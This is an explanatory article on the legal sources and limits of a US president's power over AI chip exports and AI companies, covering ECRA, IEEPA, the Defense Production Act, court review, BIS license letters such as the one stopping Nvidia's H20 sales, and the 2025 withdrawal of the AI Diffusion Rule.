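# Presidential power over AI chip exports and AI companies in the United States

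## Where a president's power over AI chips and AI companies comes from

A US president can decide which foreign buyers get the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and can put legal pressure on the American companies that build those models. Congress granted these powers in laws on export control, emergencies involving foreign threats, and military production, two of which are decades older than the AI industry. The practical question is what a president could do alone and immediately to a chip maker or an AI developer, and who could stop it.

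A president could have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, require the chip designer Nvidia to get a license for sales to a particular country, and then have BIS leave the applications undecided. A president could also declare an emergency and forbid American firms from dealing with a named foreign buyer, or make a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI) serve the government ahead of its other customers, though this last power depends on Congress keeping the relevant law from expiring. None of these actions needs a vote, and most could happen in days. A company that objects can sue, and Congress can pass a law, but both take longer.

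AI chips are unusually easy to control in this way. Only a few companies design the best ones, with Nvidia well ahead, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, mainly in Taiwan. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in data centers that can draw as much power as a city, so it is hard to assemble them unnoticed. Control is incomplete because smugglers move chips and Chinese firms make their own. Still, a government that can tell a handful of companies whom to supply has considerable influence over who can build the largest AI systems.

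### What Congress handed over

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and to regulate commerce with foreign nations. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court case that ended President Trump's emergency tariffs, the government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. The Constitution forbids even Congress to tax exports.

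Congress has delegated much of its power to regulate trade by passing statutes that let the executive branch make choices Congress could have made itself. Claussen and Meyer, in *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers*, trace this practice to the 1790s, when Congress began letting presidents adjust particular trade rules in the national interest. Later grants were broader. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let presidents regulate or prohibit cross-border business in wartime, and in 1933 Congress extended that power to any national emergency a president declared.

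Congress has decent reasons to give presidents this power. It cannot review individual shipments, some of the relevant intelligence is secret, and a president bargaining with a foreign government needs to be able to lift restrictions as well as impose them. But Claussen and Meyer argue that administrations of both parties have since claimed more power than Congress gave them, by telling courts that commerce is part of national security and therefore falls partly under the president's own constitutional authority. They found that courts seldom accepted the strongest version of this argument but usually upheld the challenged action anyway. They wrote in 2024, before the tariff ruling, which is a large exception to this pattern.

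Three delegations matter most here.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the standing law on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the act, which is in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, the president "shall control" exports of items under American jurisdiction, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. Rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extend that jurisdiction to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the law can cover a processor made in Taiwan. The president can use ECRA without declaring an emergency, and the act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions.

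The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Since the 2026 ruling, the president may not use IEEPA to impose tariffs.

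The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the president power over American industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the act lets a president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts, called rated orders, when national defense calls for it. Other parts of the act let the government pay to expand production and require companies to provide information. The president needs a national defense purpose but not a declared emergency. Recent presidents have cited the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and mineral production as national defense purposes.

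### The steel seizure of 1952

The best-known limit on a president who acts without Congress came out of a labor dispute. Steel companies and their union failed to agree on a contract in late 1951, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and President Truman believed a strike would endanger them by cutting off the steel for their weapons. A few hours before the strike, he ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He reported this to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

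The companies sued. A district judge ordered Sawyer to stop on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. On June 2, fifty-five days after the seizure, the companies won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. The DPA then included a procedure for taking property, but the government had not used it, calling it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that tracks federal spending.

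Lawyers now lean less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

1. When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, presidential power is at its maximum, because it combines the president's own authority with whatever Congress can delegate.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where events may settle the matter more than legal theory does, and where congressional inertia can invite a president to go ahead.
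3. When the act is incompatible with what Congress has expressly or implicitly willed, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb", and survives only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Truman's power was at its weakest when he made the seizure, because Congress had passed several laws on how the government could take property or deal with a strike, and he had followed none of them.

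When a president restricts chip exports under ECRA, Congress has authorized the general activity, and Jackson thought courts should give authorized acts the widest latitude. A chip maker challenging the restrictions therefore has to argue that the statute doesn't cover what the president did. The tariff challengers won with that kind of argument, in a case decided on whether "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA include taxing. If a president seized a frontier AI company's data centers without statutory authority, the situation would look much more like the steel case.

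Three justices dissented in *Youngstown* in 1952. Chief Justice Vinson pointed out that Congress had voted tens of billions of dollars for weapons made of steel, so Truman could be seen as keeping Congress's programs alive. The dissenters' concern still applies, since a real emergency may not wait for a bill. Jackson answered that Congress can grant emergency powers quickly when it wants to, and that the framers probably suspected such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He thought emergency powers were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. That standard is hard for ECRA, IEEPA and the DPA to meet, because the president normally decides both when to use a power under them and when to stop.

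### Abrupt decisions and self-serving ones

People who object to a president's use of these powers may be objecting to either of two quite different things.

An abrupt decision takes effect with little or no warning, explanation or consultation. For example, BIS might write to a chip maker on a Friday to say that it will need a license from Monday to keep selling a processor to Malaysia. The company may lose a lot of money, but BIS may also have an excellent reason to act quickly. If it has learned that the chips are being passed on to a hostile military, a month's notice would give the buyer a month to stock up.

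A self-serving decision advances the president's own money, office or political fortunes instead of the purposes Congress wrote into the law. Such a decision need not be hasty. BIS could spend six months on a license application, consult every relevant department, write a careful memorandum and approve the sale, when the real reason for the approval was the buyer's investment in a business owned by the president's family. If the buyer invested in exchange for the license, the investment was a bribe, but a prosecutor would have to prove the exchange. Without that proof, the license might be valid.

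A lawful act can be abrupt, self-serving, both or neither, and a remedy for one problem may do little about the other. Waiting periods slow down a president who acts on impulse, but a president who is selling favors can wait them out. Financial disclosure and a duty to give reasons do more against self-dealing, but they would not have helped the company in the Malaysian example.

### What courts can do

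The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, addresses both problems where it applies. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before making it final, so the final rule does not come as a surprise. Courts must set aside agency action that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or exceeds the agency's authority. An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. The president's family finances would be such a factor, if a plaintiff could show that they influenced the decision.

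However, the APA often does not apply to national security decisions. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) explains that agencies can skip the notice-and-comment steps when they perform a military or foreign affairs function, and that the Supreme Court has held that the APA does not cover the president's own acts. It can therefore matter a great deal whether the president or a cabinet secretary makes the final decision. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border count as foreign affairs functions. Donohue doubts that courts will simply accept this, because they have been reading the exceptions more narrowly. The dispute matters less for chip exports, because ECRA has its own exclusion from the APA.

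Where a statute bars a challenge under the APA, a challenger may still seek ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review, in which a court asks whether an official plainly broke a clear statutory command. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) shows how limited this option is. Texas and a local landowner argued that the commission had no authority to license a private nuclear waste store. The Court held that they could not sue under the licensing law because they had not been parties to the commission's proceeding, and it also rejected their ultra vires claim. To win such a claim, a challenger must show that the agency acted "in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition", not just that it misread its statute. The claim still fails if the statute provides another adequate way to get judicial review or rules out all other forms of it.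 The Court repeated a lower court's description of such claims as a "Hail Mary pass". *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports legal experts' view that the ruling may make illegal executive action harder to challenge well beyond nuclear licensing.

A plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and a court can remedy. Nvidia would have standing if BIS blocked a sale, because lost revenue is a concrete injury. It is hard to say who would have standing if BIS approved one. Someone who fears that the chips will strengthen a foreign army shares that fear with the whole country, and courts generally leave such grievances to elections. Lawsuits are therefore a much better check on a president who blocks exports than on one who allows them.

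Even a plaintiff who gets into court faces judicial deference, the reluctance of judges to second-guess the executive on national security, where officials have secret information that judges lack. For forty years this deference included accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts have decided for themselves what the statute means. Within months of that ruling, an appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its legal authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash, open-source software that masks the origin of cryptocurrency payments. But Donohue cautions against expecting too much from the change, since the old rule had decided few national security cases. Judges also still tend to trust the government on facts. In March 2025 a trial court in Washington upheld a refusal to lift someone's sanctions, stressing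 the respect it owed to the government's inferences from evidence. A chip maker would therefore do better to challenge BIS's interpretation of the word "export" than its assessment of the Chinese military.

A company that cannot sue under the APA can still bring constitutional claims, even against the president's own orders, as the steel companies did. It might argue under the First Amendment that the government punished it for its speech, or under the Fifth that the government took its property without due process. An AI developer that has publicly quarreled with the White House could have a stronger case under the Constitution than under any of the trade statutes.

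A successful court challenge may still take a long time. Trump announced the first IEEPA tariffs on February 1, 2025. They stayed in effect after lower courts ruled against them because those courts paused their own rulings during the appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Supreme Court decided the case more than a year after the announcement, compared with the eight weeks the steel companies had waited.

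### What Congress can do

Congress can end or narrow any of these powers by legislation, but the president can veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 senators are enough to protect a president's decision. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena records, which can expose a self-serving decision but not reverse it. Congress has more leverage through appropriations, because it funds BIS and a president may hesitate to veto a whole spending bill over one condition attached to it.

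If a power has an expiry date, Congress can end it without overcoming a veto, because a president who wants to keep it needs Congress to renew it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) has had an expiry date from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress moved that date in December 2025 from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A bill pending in August 2026 would have added five more years. It is doubtful that such deadlines restrain presidents, since Congress has usually renewed the law. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two known lapses in the past forty years, the latest in the fall of 2025.

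Claussen and Meyer would put the deadline on the president's individual decisions, so that a trade restriction imposed for economic security would end after 90 or 180 days unless Congress acted. The deadline would apply to an abrupt ban on chip sales but not to a license to sell them, however the buyer obtained it, because a license is not a restriction.

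## The Export Control Reform Act and the power to stop a chip sale

Companies can export most American goods without government approval, but they need a license to export an AI chip if the chip is powerful enough and the destination sensitive enough, if the buyer is on a government blacklist, or if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has told the seller that this particular sale needs one. BIS can widen any of these requirements without first asking for public comment, and a seller who thinks BIS has made a mistake has very few ways to challenge it in court.

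### From the control list to a license

BIS publishes the Commerce Control List as part of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that carry out ECRA. Each entry describes a type of product by its technical properties and gives the reasons for controlling it, which determine which countries it needs a license to be exported to. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) gave AI chips their own entry. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so the controls came into force before BIS took comments. The list mostly covers hardware, although a short-lived rule of January 2025 added the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training).

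Whether a chip needs a license depends on some simple arithmetic. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise close to its best products. A year later BIS closed that gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test for connections and relied on a score called total processing performance:

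*score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers the chip works on*

The stricter tier of controls starts at a performance score of 4,800, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a summary of the rule by the law firm Wiley. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has that score, and Nvidia's H100 scores almost 16,000. BIS also limited the score per square millimeter of silicon, so that companies couldn't get around the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one. For some weaker chips, the seller only had to notify BIS before shipping.

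Nvidia then designed the H20, mainly for China. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier for chips of its kind began. The H20 was far slower than the H100 at training models, but it could fetch data from its memory faster, which matters a lot when a finished model is answering users.

When a sale requires a license, BIS reviews the application under a policy that depends on the product and destination. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a good reason for an exception. The 2022 and 2023 rules set a presumption of denial for the most powerful chips going to China. This was close to a ban, but BIS could end it by rewriting a few lines of its own regulations, or make an exception for a single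 buyer.

BIS is supposed to consult other departments on license applications. Under Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, the State, Defense and Energy departments can review applications and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy. The committee's chair, whom the secretary of commerce appoints, normally decides after hearing from the other departments and does not have to follow the majority. The U.S. Code allows the committee to decide by majority vote on a few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology". A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, both of which decide by majority vote, and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for an application to be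 resolved or reach the president.

This procedure lets departments check one another but does little to constrain a president. The secretary of commerce exercises ECRA's powers on the president's behalf, so the president can direct the secretary from the start instead of waiting for an appeal. A president can also rewrite the executive order. An applicant still waiting on day 91 can't sue under the APA, the usual basis for challenging an agency's delay, because ECRA excludes it.

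A company on the blacklist, called the Entity List, generally can't receive anything covered by the export regulations unless BIS grants a license, and BIS usually presumes that it will deny one. The End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, decides which companies go on the list. It needs a majority to add a company and unanimity to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed even if all the others want to remove it.

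### Chips made abroad

BIS controls chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, even if they never enter the United States. Teter explains in *Out of Control* that the rule depends on what the product is, what technology went into making it, and where it is going or who will use it. The technology test covers products made directly with certain American technology. It also covers products of a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology, even if nothing American ends up in the product. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment, so this test excludes very few AI chips. The version of the rule for AI chips is still fairly narrow, because the chip must also meet the performance thresholds. According to Wiley's summary, the 2023 rule applied whenever a party to the deal had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American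 arms embargo, such as China, so a Chinese firm couldn't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Teter objects mainly to another version, which the first Trump administration introduced in 2020 to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. For certain companies on the Entity List, this version applies even if the product itself isn't sensitive. The disk drive maker Seagate, for example, used machines in Singapore to coat the surfaces of hard drives. The drives were ordinary goods, and Seagate could lawfully send the machines to Singapore, but the machines were products of controlled American technology. Selling the drives to Huawei therefore required a license, which Seagate didn't have. It settled with BIS in 2023 for $300 million.

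BIS has since applied this approach to many more companies. The 2022 chip rule extended the foreign product controls on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. By Teter's count, the companies subject to the broad version now include more than 150 connected to Huawei and nearly 100 that the government says support Chinese AI.

In September 2025 BIS went further with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. This added tens of thousands of companies at once. Teter points out that ownership is a poor guide to who will pass goods on. A company would be covered if fifty listed firms each held 1 percent and British investors held the rest, though none of the fifty could control it. It would not be covered if one listed firm held 49 percent and thousands of small shareholders held the rest. The administration suspended the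 rule for a year that November, after China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earth metals.

### The letter that stopped the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop a chip sale without changing the control list or the Entity List. Its regulations allow it to inform people "individually by specific notice" that a particular export needs a license, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter. BIS doesn't have to publish these letters, and the public may learn of one only because the recipient warns its shareholders. The Biden administration used such letters in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 to China without a license, about six weeks before it released the first chip rule.

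On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) disclosed both messages in a filing the next day. It reported that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. The requirement applied to sales to China and other embargoed countries, and to companies with headquarters or parents there. The government said it imposed the requirement because of the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

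That risk was plausible. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, quoted a group that argued the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing limits on supercomputers. If the group was right, the old rules restricted that use but did not prevent it. A license requirement lets BIS refuse a sale before the chips leave, which is much easier than proving afterwards what a buyer in China did with them.

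Nvidia at first expected the letter to result in charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. On May 28, Nvidia (2025) reported that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. Nvidia still made a profit of $18.8 billion in the quarter it reported, so it could absorb the loss. A smaller chip maker that had designed its only product around the published thresholds might have gone bankrupt.

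Nvidia didn't sue. That summer the administration agreed to license H20 sales again. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration expected 15 percent of the revenue, even though ECRA bars fees for license applications, and that it had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

### The limits written into the act

ECRA opens with a statement of policy that appears to constrain the government. Under the U.S. Code, the government is to use export controls after full consideration of their effect on the economy and "only to the extent necessary" to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy. It should impose controls without other countries only to protect specific interests, and it should avoid damaging American leadership in technology. The system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The final paragraph lets officials use their authority "only in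 furtherance of all of the objectives" in the previous ten paragraphs.

In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) reads the economic provisions as a limit on what BIS may do about AI. But ECRA's objectives conflict. BIS could cite the goal of preserving American military superiority to stop H20 sales, or the goal of keeping American companies competitive to allow them. Even the paragraph that calls for predictability calls for "flexibility" to address new threats. The objectives would be more useful for challenging a self-serving decision, since enriching an official is not one of them, but someone would have to prove the motive in a court willing to hear the evidence.

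Section 4821 makes such a hearing unlikely. It exempts the "functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's requirements for rulemaking and hearings, and from its provisions on judicial review. BIS may still choose to take comments, and often does, but nobody can sue under the APA because BIS skipped them or gave bad reasons for its decision.

A company can still challenge a BIS fine in court. In principle, a chip maker could test a control by violating it and then challenging the penalty, but this would be reckless because a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The president must also notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the export regulations, and explain the reason for the change. The committees can't block the change, and the requirement doesn't appear to cover a letter to a single company, because such a letter doesn't amend the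 regulations.

Companies can still bring constitutional claims too, but these don't fit an ordinary licensing dispute well. FedEx argued in a trial court that BIS had violated its right to due process, and lost. Teter thinks a badly hurt American company might someday claim that BIS had taken its property without compensation. Such claims are hard to win, and a company that won would get money but not regain access to the market. The remaining way to challenge a licensing decision is ultra vires review.

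### Two defeats in the D.C. Circuit

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government in two ultra vires cases under ECRA, eleven days apart in July 2022.

In 2011 FedEx settled charges over six violations for $370,000. In 2017 BIS charged it with 53 more, for helping to send aircraft parts and other equipment to organizations on the Entity List in France and Pakistan. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a package only if the recipient's name exactly matched the name on the list. FedEx paid $500,000 and then sued. The company, which handles about 15 million packages a day, argued that BIS couldn't hold it liable for aiding violations it didn't know about.

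In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of FedEx's suit. ECRA requires willfulness for criminal penalties but mentions no state of mind in the civil provision on aiding violations, so BIS's interpretation did not contradict the text. FedEx had also asked for an easier test, arguing that ECRA bars only APA review, not other kinds of judicial review. The court refused because an easier test would have let FedEx use an ultra vires claim to get much the same review that Congress had taken away.

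Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, had a better argument. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020 with ten other Chinese companies, saying the company used forced labor by members of Muslim minorities. The company disputed this and also argued that the department had no power to list anyone on human rights grounds. ECRA requires the secretary to list foreigners who threaten the United States "pursuant to" a particular paragraph. That paragraph covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure, and human rights appear in a separate one.

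In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit was not persuaded that using the existing list for human rights abusers was unlawful. ECRA also lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, as long as no law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the act's stated purposes, and nothing in the act forbids listing companies for abusing them. At the hearing, the company's lawyers conceded that the secretary could probably have made a separate list of human rights abusers, which weakened their objection to using the existing one.

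Changji Esquel also argued that the department had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The judges doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules could ever support an ultra vires claim. Even if it could, they would not examine whether the facts were sufficient, because Congress had excluded that kind of review. They were denying a preliminary injunction, so they decided only that the company was likely to lose.

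An ultra vires challenger has to find a clear prohibition, and ECRA consists mostly of grants of power. If Nvidia had sued over the H20, it would have needed a provision that plainly forbids BIS to require a license for that chip, and the act has none. Showing that the supercomputer risk was exaggerated, or that BIS had ignored the economic cost, would have been a serious argument under the APA, but an ultra vires claim can't rest on disputes about facts and judgment. The test already favors the government, and the court gives the executive extra deference on national security.

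Teter calls the court's interpretation of the "any other action" clause poor and hopes other courts will reject it. If they don't, Teter would distinguish the case on the ground that ECRA at least mentions human rights as a purpose, whereas an embargo on consumer goods used to win trade concessions has much less support in the text. Teter also argues that if "any other action" covers anything a president calls foreign policy, Congress may have delegated its power without any guiding principle, which the Constitution forbids. The argument is respectable, but the Supreme Court very rarely strikes down a statute on this ground, and Teter also expects challenges to fail.

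*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, probably doesn't help these challengers either. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) considers whether the decision threatens the Entity List and concludes that courts would likely still uphold BIS's broad use of "national security". More fundamentally, the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's section on judicial review, which ECRA excludes. The D.C. Circuit had also described ultra vires review as harder on challengers than the old deference, so ending that deference doesn't obviously change the stricter test.

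### Whether BIS needs this much freedom

The best argument for leaving BIS's powers unchanged is that buyers and sellers adapt to its rules. Buyers can set up a new company faster than officials can investigate the old one, and can stock up if they get any warning of a new rule. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit legally under published limits. If BIS had needed a year to change each limit, its rules would always have lagged behind Nvidia's latest chip.

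This is a good reason to let BIS act without notice, but a weaker reason for never making it defend the action afterwards. It also doesn't fit the H20 especially well, because Nvidia had been selling the chip in China for about a year before the letter and its specifications were already known. Since the letter described the affected chips by their performance, BIS could have published the same description as a rule that took effect at once, as it did in 2022, and taken comments later. Nvidia would have lost just as much money, but outsiders could have seen and criticized the government's reasons.

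Public comments can be useful. When BIS asked the public in 2018 about controlling fourteen categories of emerging technology, including AI, respondents objected to restricting whole categories before anyone had studied the security risks. BIS has since issued few controls on AI software. Cremean thinks this restraint was right and doubts even hardware controls, arguing that they may have marginal short-term benefits but be counterproductive overall if they push China to build its own industry. An agency should have to answer that kind of claim whether or not it is correct, but section 4821 means that BIS doesn't have to.

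Secrecy is a harder problem for the critics. BIS may know about a buyer from an informant or an intercepted message, and explaining its decision could expose the source. In a 1948 case on airline routes, Justice Jackson wrote that it "would be intolerable" for courts without the relevant information to overturn executive decisions based on properly held secrets. The D.C. Circuit reasoned in the FedEx case that judges know little about which goods could strengthen a foreign military, and that a mistake could do serious harm.

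Moloney accepts most of this but thinks BIS explains too little. Companies on the Entity List often get thin reasons and wait a long time for a decision on removal. Moloney wants the committee to give listed companies a factual justification, cite the part of ECRA it relies on, and publish realistic deadlines, with more money and staff to meet them. These requests are modest. Citing a paragraph of a statute wouldn't expose an informant, and clearer reasons would help BIS if a court ever reviewed its decisions closely. But the proposals rely on BIS to restrain itself, so they would help least if its officials had something to hide.

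Donohue's stronger reply on secrecy is that Congress already lets courts review national security decisions based on classified evidence. A group that the State Department designates as a foreign terrorist organization can sue, and judges must set the designation aside if it is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record, including classified information that the government submits to the court. Donohue also notes that a court held in 2014 that the process for getting off the government's No Fly List violated the APA, and the government then changed the process. Judges who can handle secrets about terrorists can probably handle secrets about chip buyers too, although chip controls might raise more technical questions.

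Teter asks why the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earth metals if the rule was necessary to keep American technology from hostile militaries. Teter concludes that officials were using national security as a pretext for economic bargaining. The administration can reasonably answer that weapons makers need rare earths too, that ECRA lists carrying out foreign policy among its purposes, and that governments routinely give up one useful security measure to get another. But officials could use the same answer to defend almost any trade, including a bad one, and a court is unlikely to examine whether a trade was good or bad.

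Broad power also has defenders outside government. In *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker*, Global Labor Justice-International Labor Rights Forum welcomed the Changji Esquel decision as a warning to companies that profit from forced labor. A court that read ECRA as narrowly as Teter does might have taken the mill off the list. People who want judges to restrain BIS over chips should expect the same restraint in forced labor cases.

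The D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) shows what ordinary review would offer. The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under a different statute, without ECRA's exclusion from the APA. The drone maker DJI challenged its place on that list, arguing among other things that the Pentagon lacked evidence and had explained itself inadequately. The court considered these arguments, which were of the kind that Changji Esquel could not get the same court to consider. It affirmed the ruling against DJI in part, reversed it in part and sent the case back. DJI had sued in 2024 and got this partial victory in August 2026. After a wait that long, a chip maker's customers might no longer want the chip.

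## The 2025 withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

Hardly anyone can sue when BIS lifts a restriction, because that rarely hurts anyone as directly as the Pentagon's list hurt DJI. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export AI chips to almost anywhere in the world. The same week, it announced plans to supply large numbers of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

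### What the rule would have done

The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came out a week before President Biden left office. Until then a company in Poland or Malaysia could usually buy as many American AI chips as it could afford, while buyers in China and several dozen other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, needed a license. The new rule made the license requirement worldwide, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). How much this mattered to a buyer depended on the country:

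- Buyers in 18 close partners of the United States, such as Japan, Taiwan and Britain, could use an exception and faced few limits.
- Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.
- Buyers everywhere else, including the two Gulf states, India, Israel and Switzerland, shared a national cap.

The cap was 790 million points of total processing performance per country through 2027, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer didn't count toward the cap. A data center operator could get a separate, larger allowance by meeting security conditions (Mayer Brown, 2025). American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country.

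BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The rule required a license to send the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights secret, abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS left out models whose weights anyone can download, since a license requirement can't retrieve a published file. Foreign customers could still have used a closed model over the internet, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's servers.

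The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the country should not offshore a critical technology, and that the world's AI should run on American systems under agreed security standards. These aims conflict, since a buyer who reaches the rule's cap on chips may turn to a Chinese supplier. But the rule did address a weakness in the older controls, which let a Chinese company rent or acquire chips in a country where nobody needed a license.

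### Withdrawal by press release

The rule took effect immediately, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies had 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced in a BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement.

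The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kessler promised to share AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day, including a warning about the use of American chips to train Chinese models. The research firm Kharon read this as a narrower focus on China's access.

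But the administration could have moved quickly without a press release, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking steps. BIS could have published a short rule repealing the old one with immediate effect. It would have needed to notify a committee in each house of Congress and specify which paragraphs it was deleting and which it was keeping. BIS did neither in the press release, and the lack of exact wording caused trouble a year later.

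Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that in late July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still promising a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. A group of senators wanted the replacement to keep the old rule's safeguards on overseas data centers, because foreign governments were offering companies generous subsidies to build there.

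A draft leaked in March 2026 would have given the lightest treatment to purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). For projects with more than 200,000 chips, the foreign government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the draft could help keep chips from spreading but worried that the administration wanted to use licenses as leverage over allies. A White House official told Axios that the draft didn't reflect Trump's views. The administration had withdrawn it by March 13.

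### The Congressional Review Act

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce should have sent the decision to Congress first.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days, counted in a special way, to use a fast procedure for disapproving the rule. In the Senate, 30 members can force a disapproval resolution out of committee, and opponents can't filibuster it. The president can still veto it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* notes. The act borrows its definition of a rule from the APA, but ECRA's exclusion from the APA doesn't exempt ECRA rules from the review act,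 which is a separate chapter of the U.S. Code that ECRA doesn't mention.

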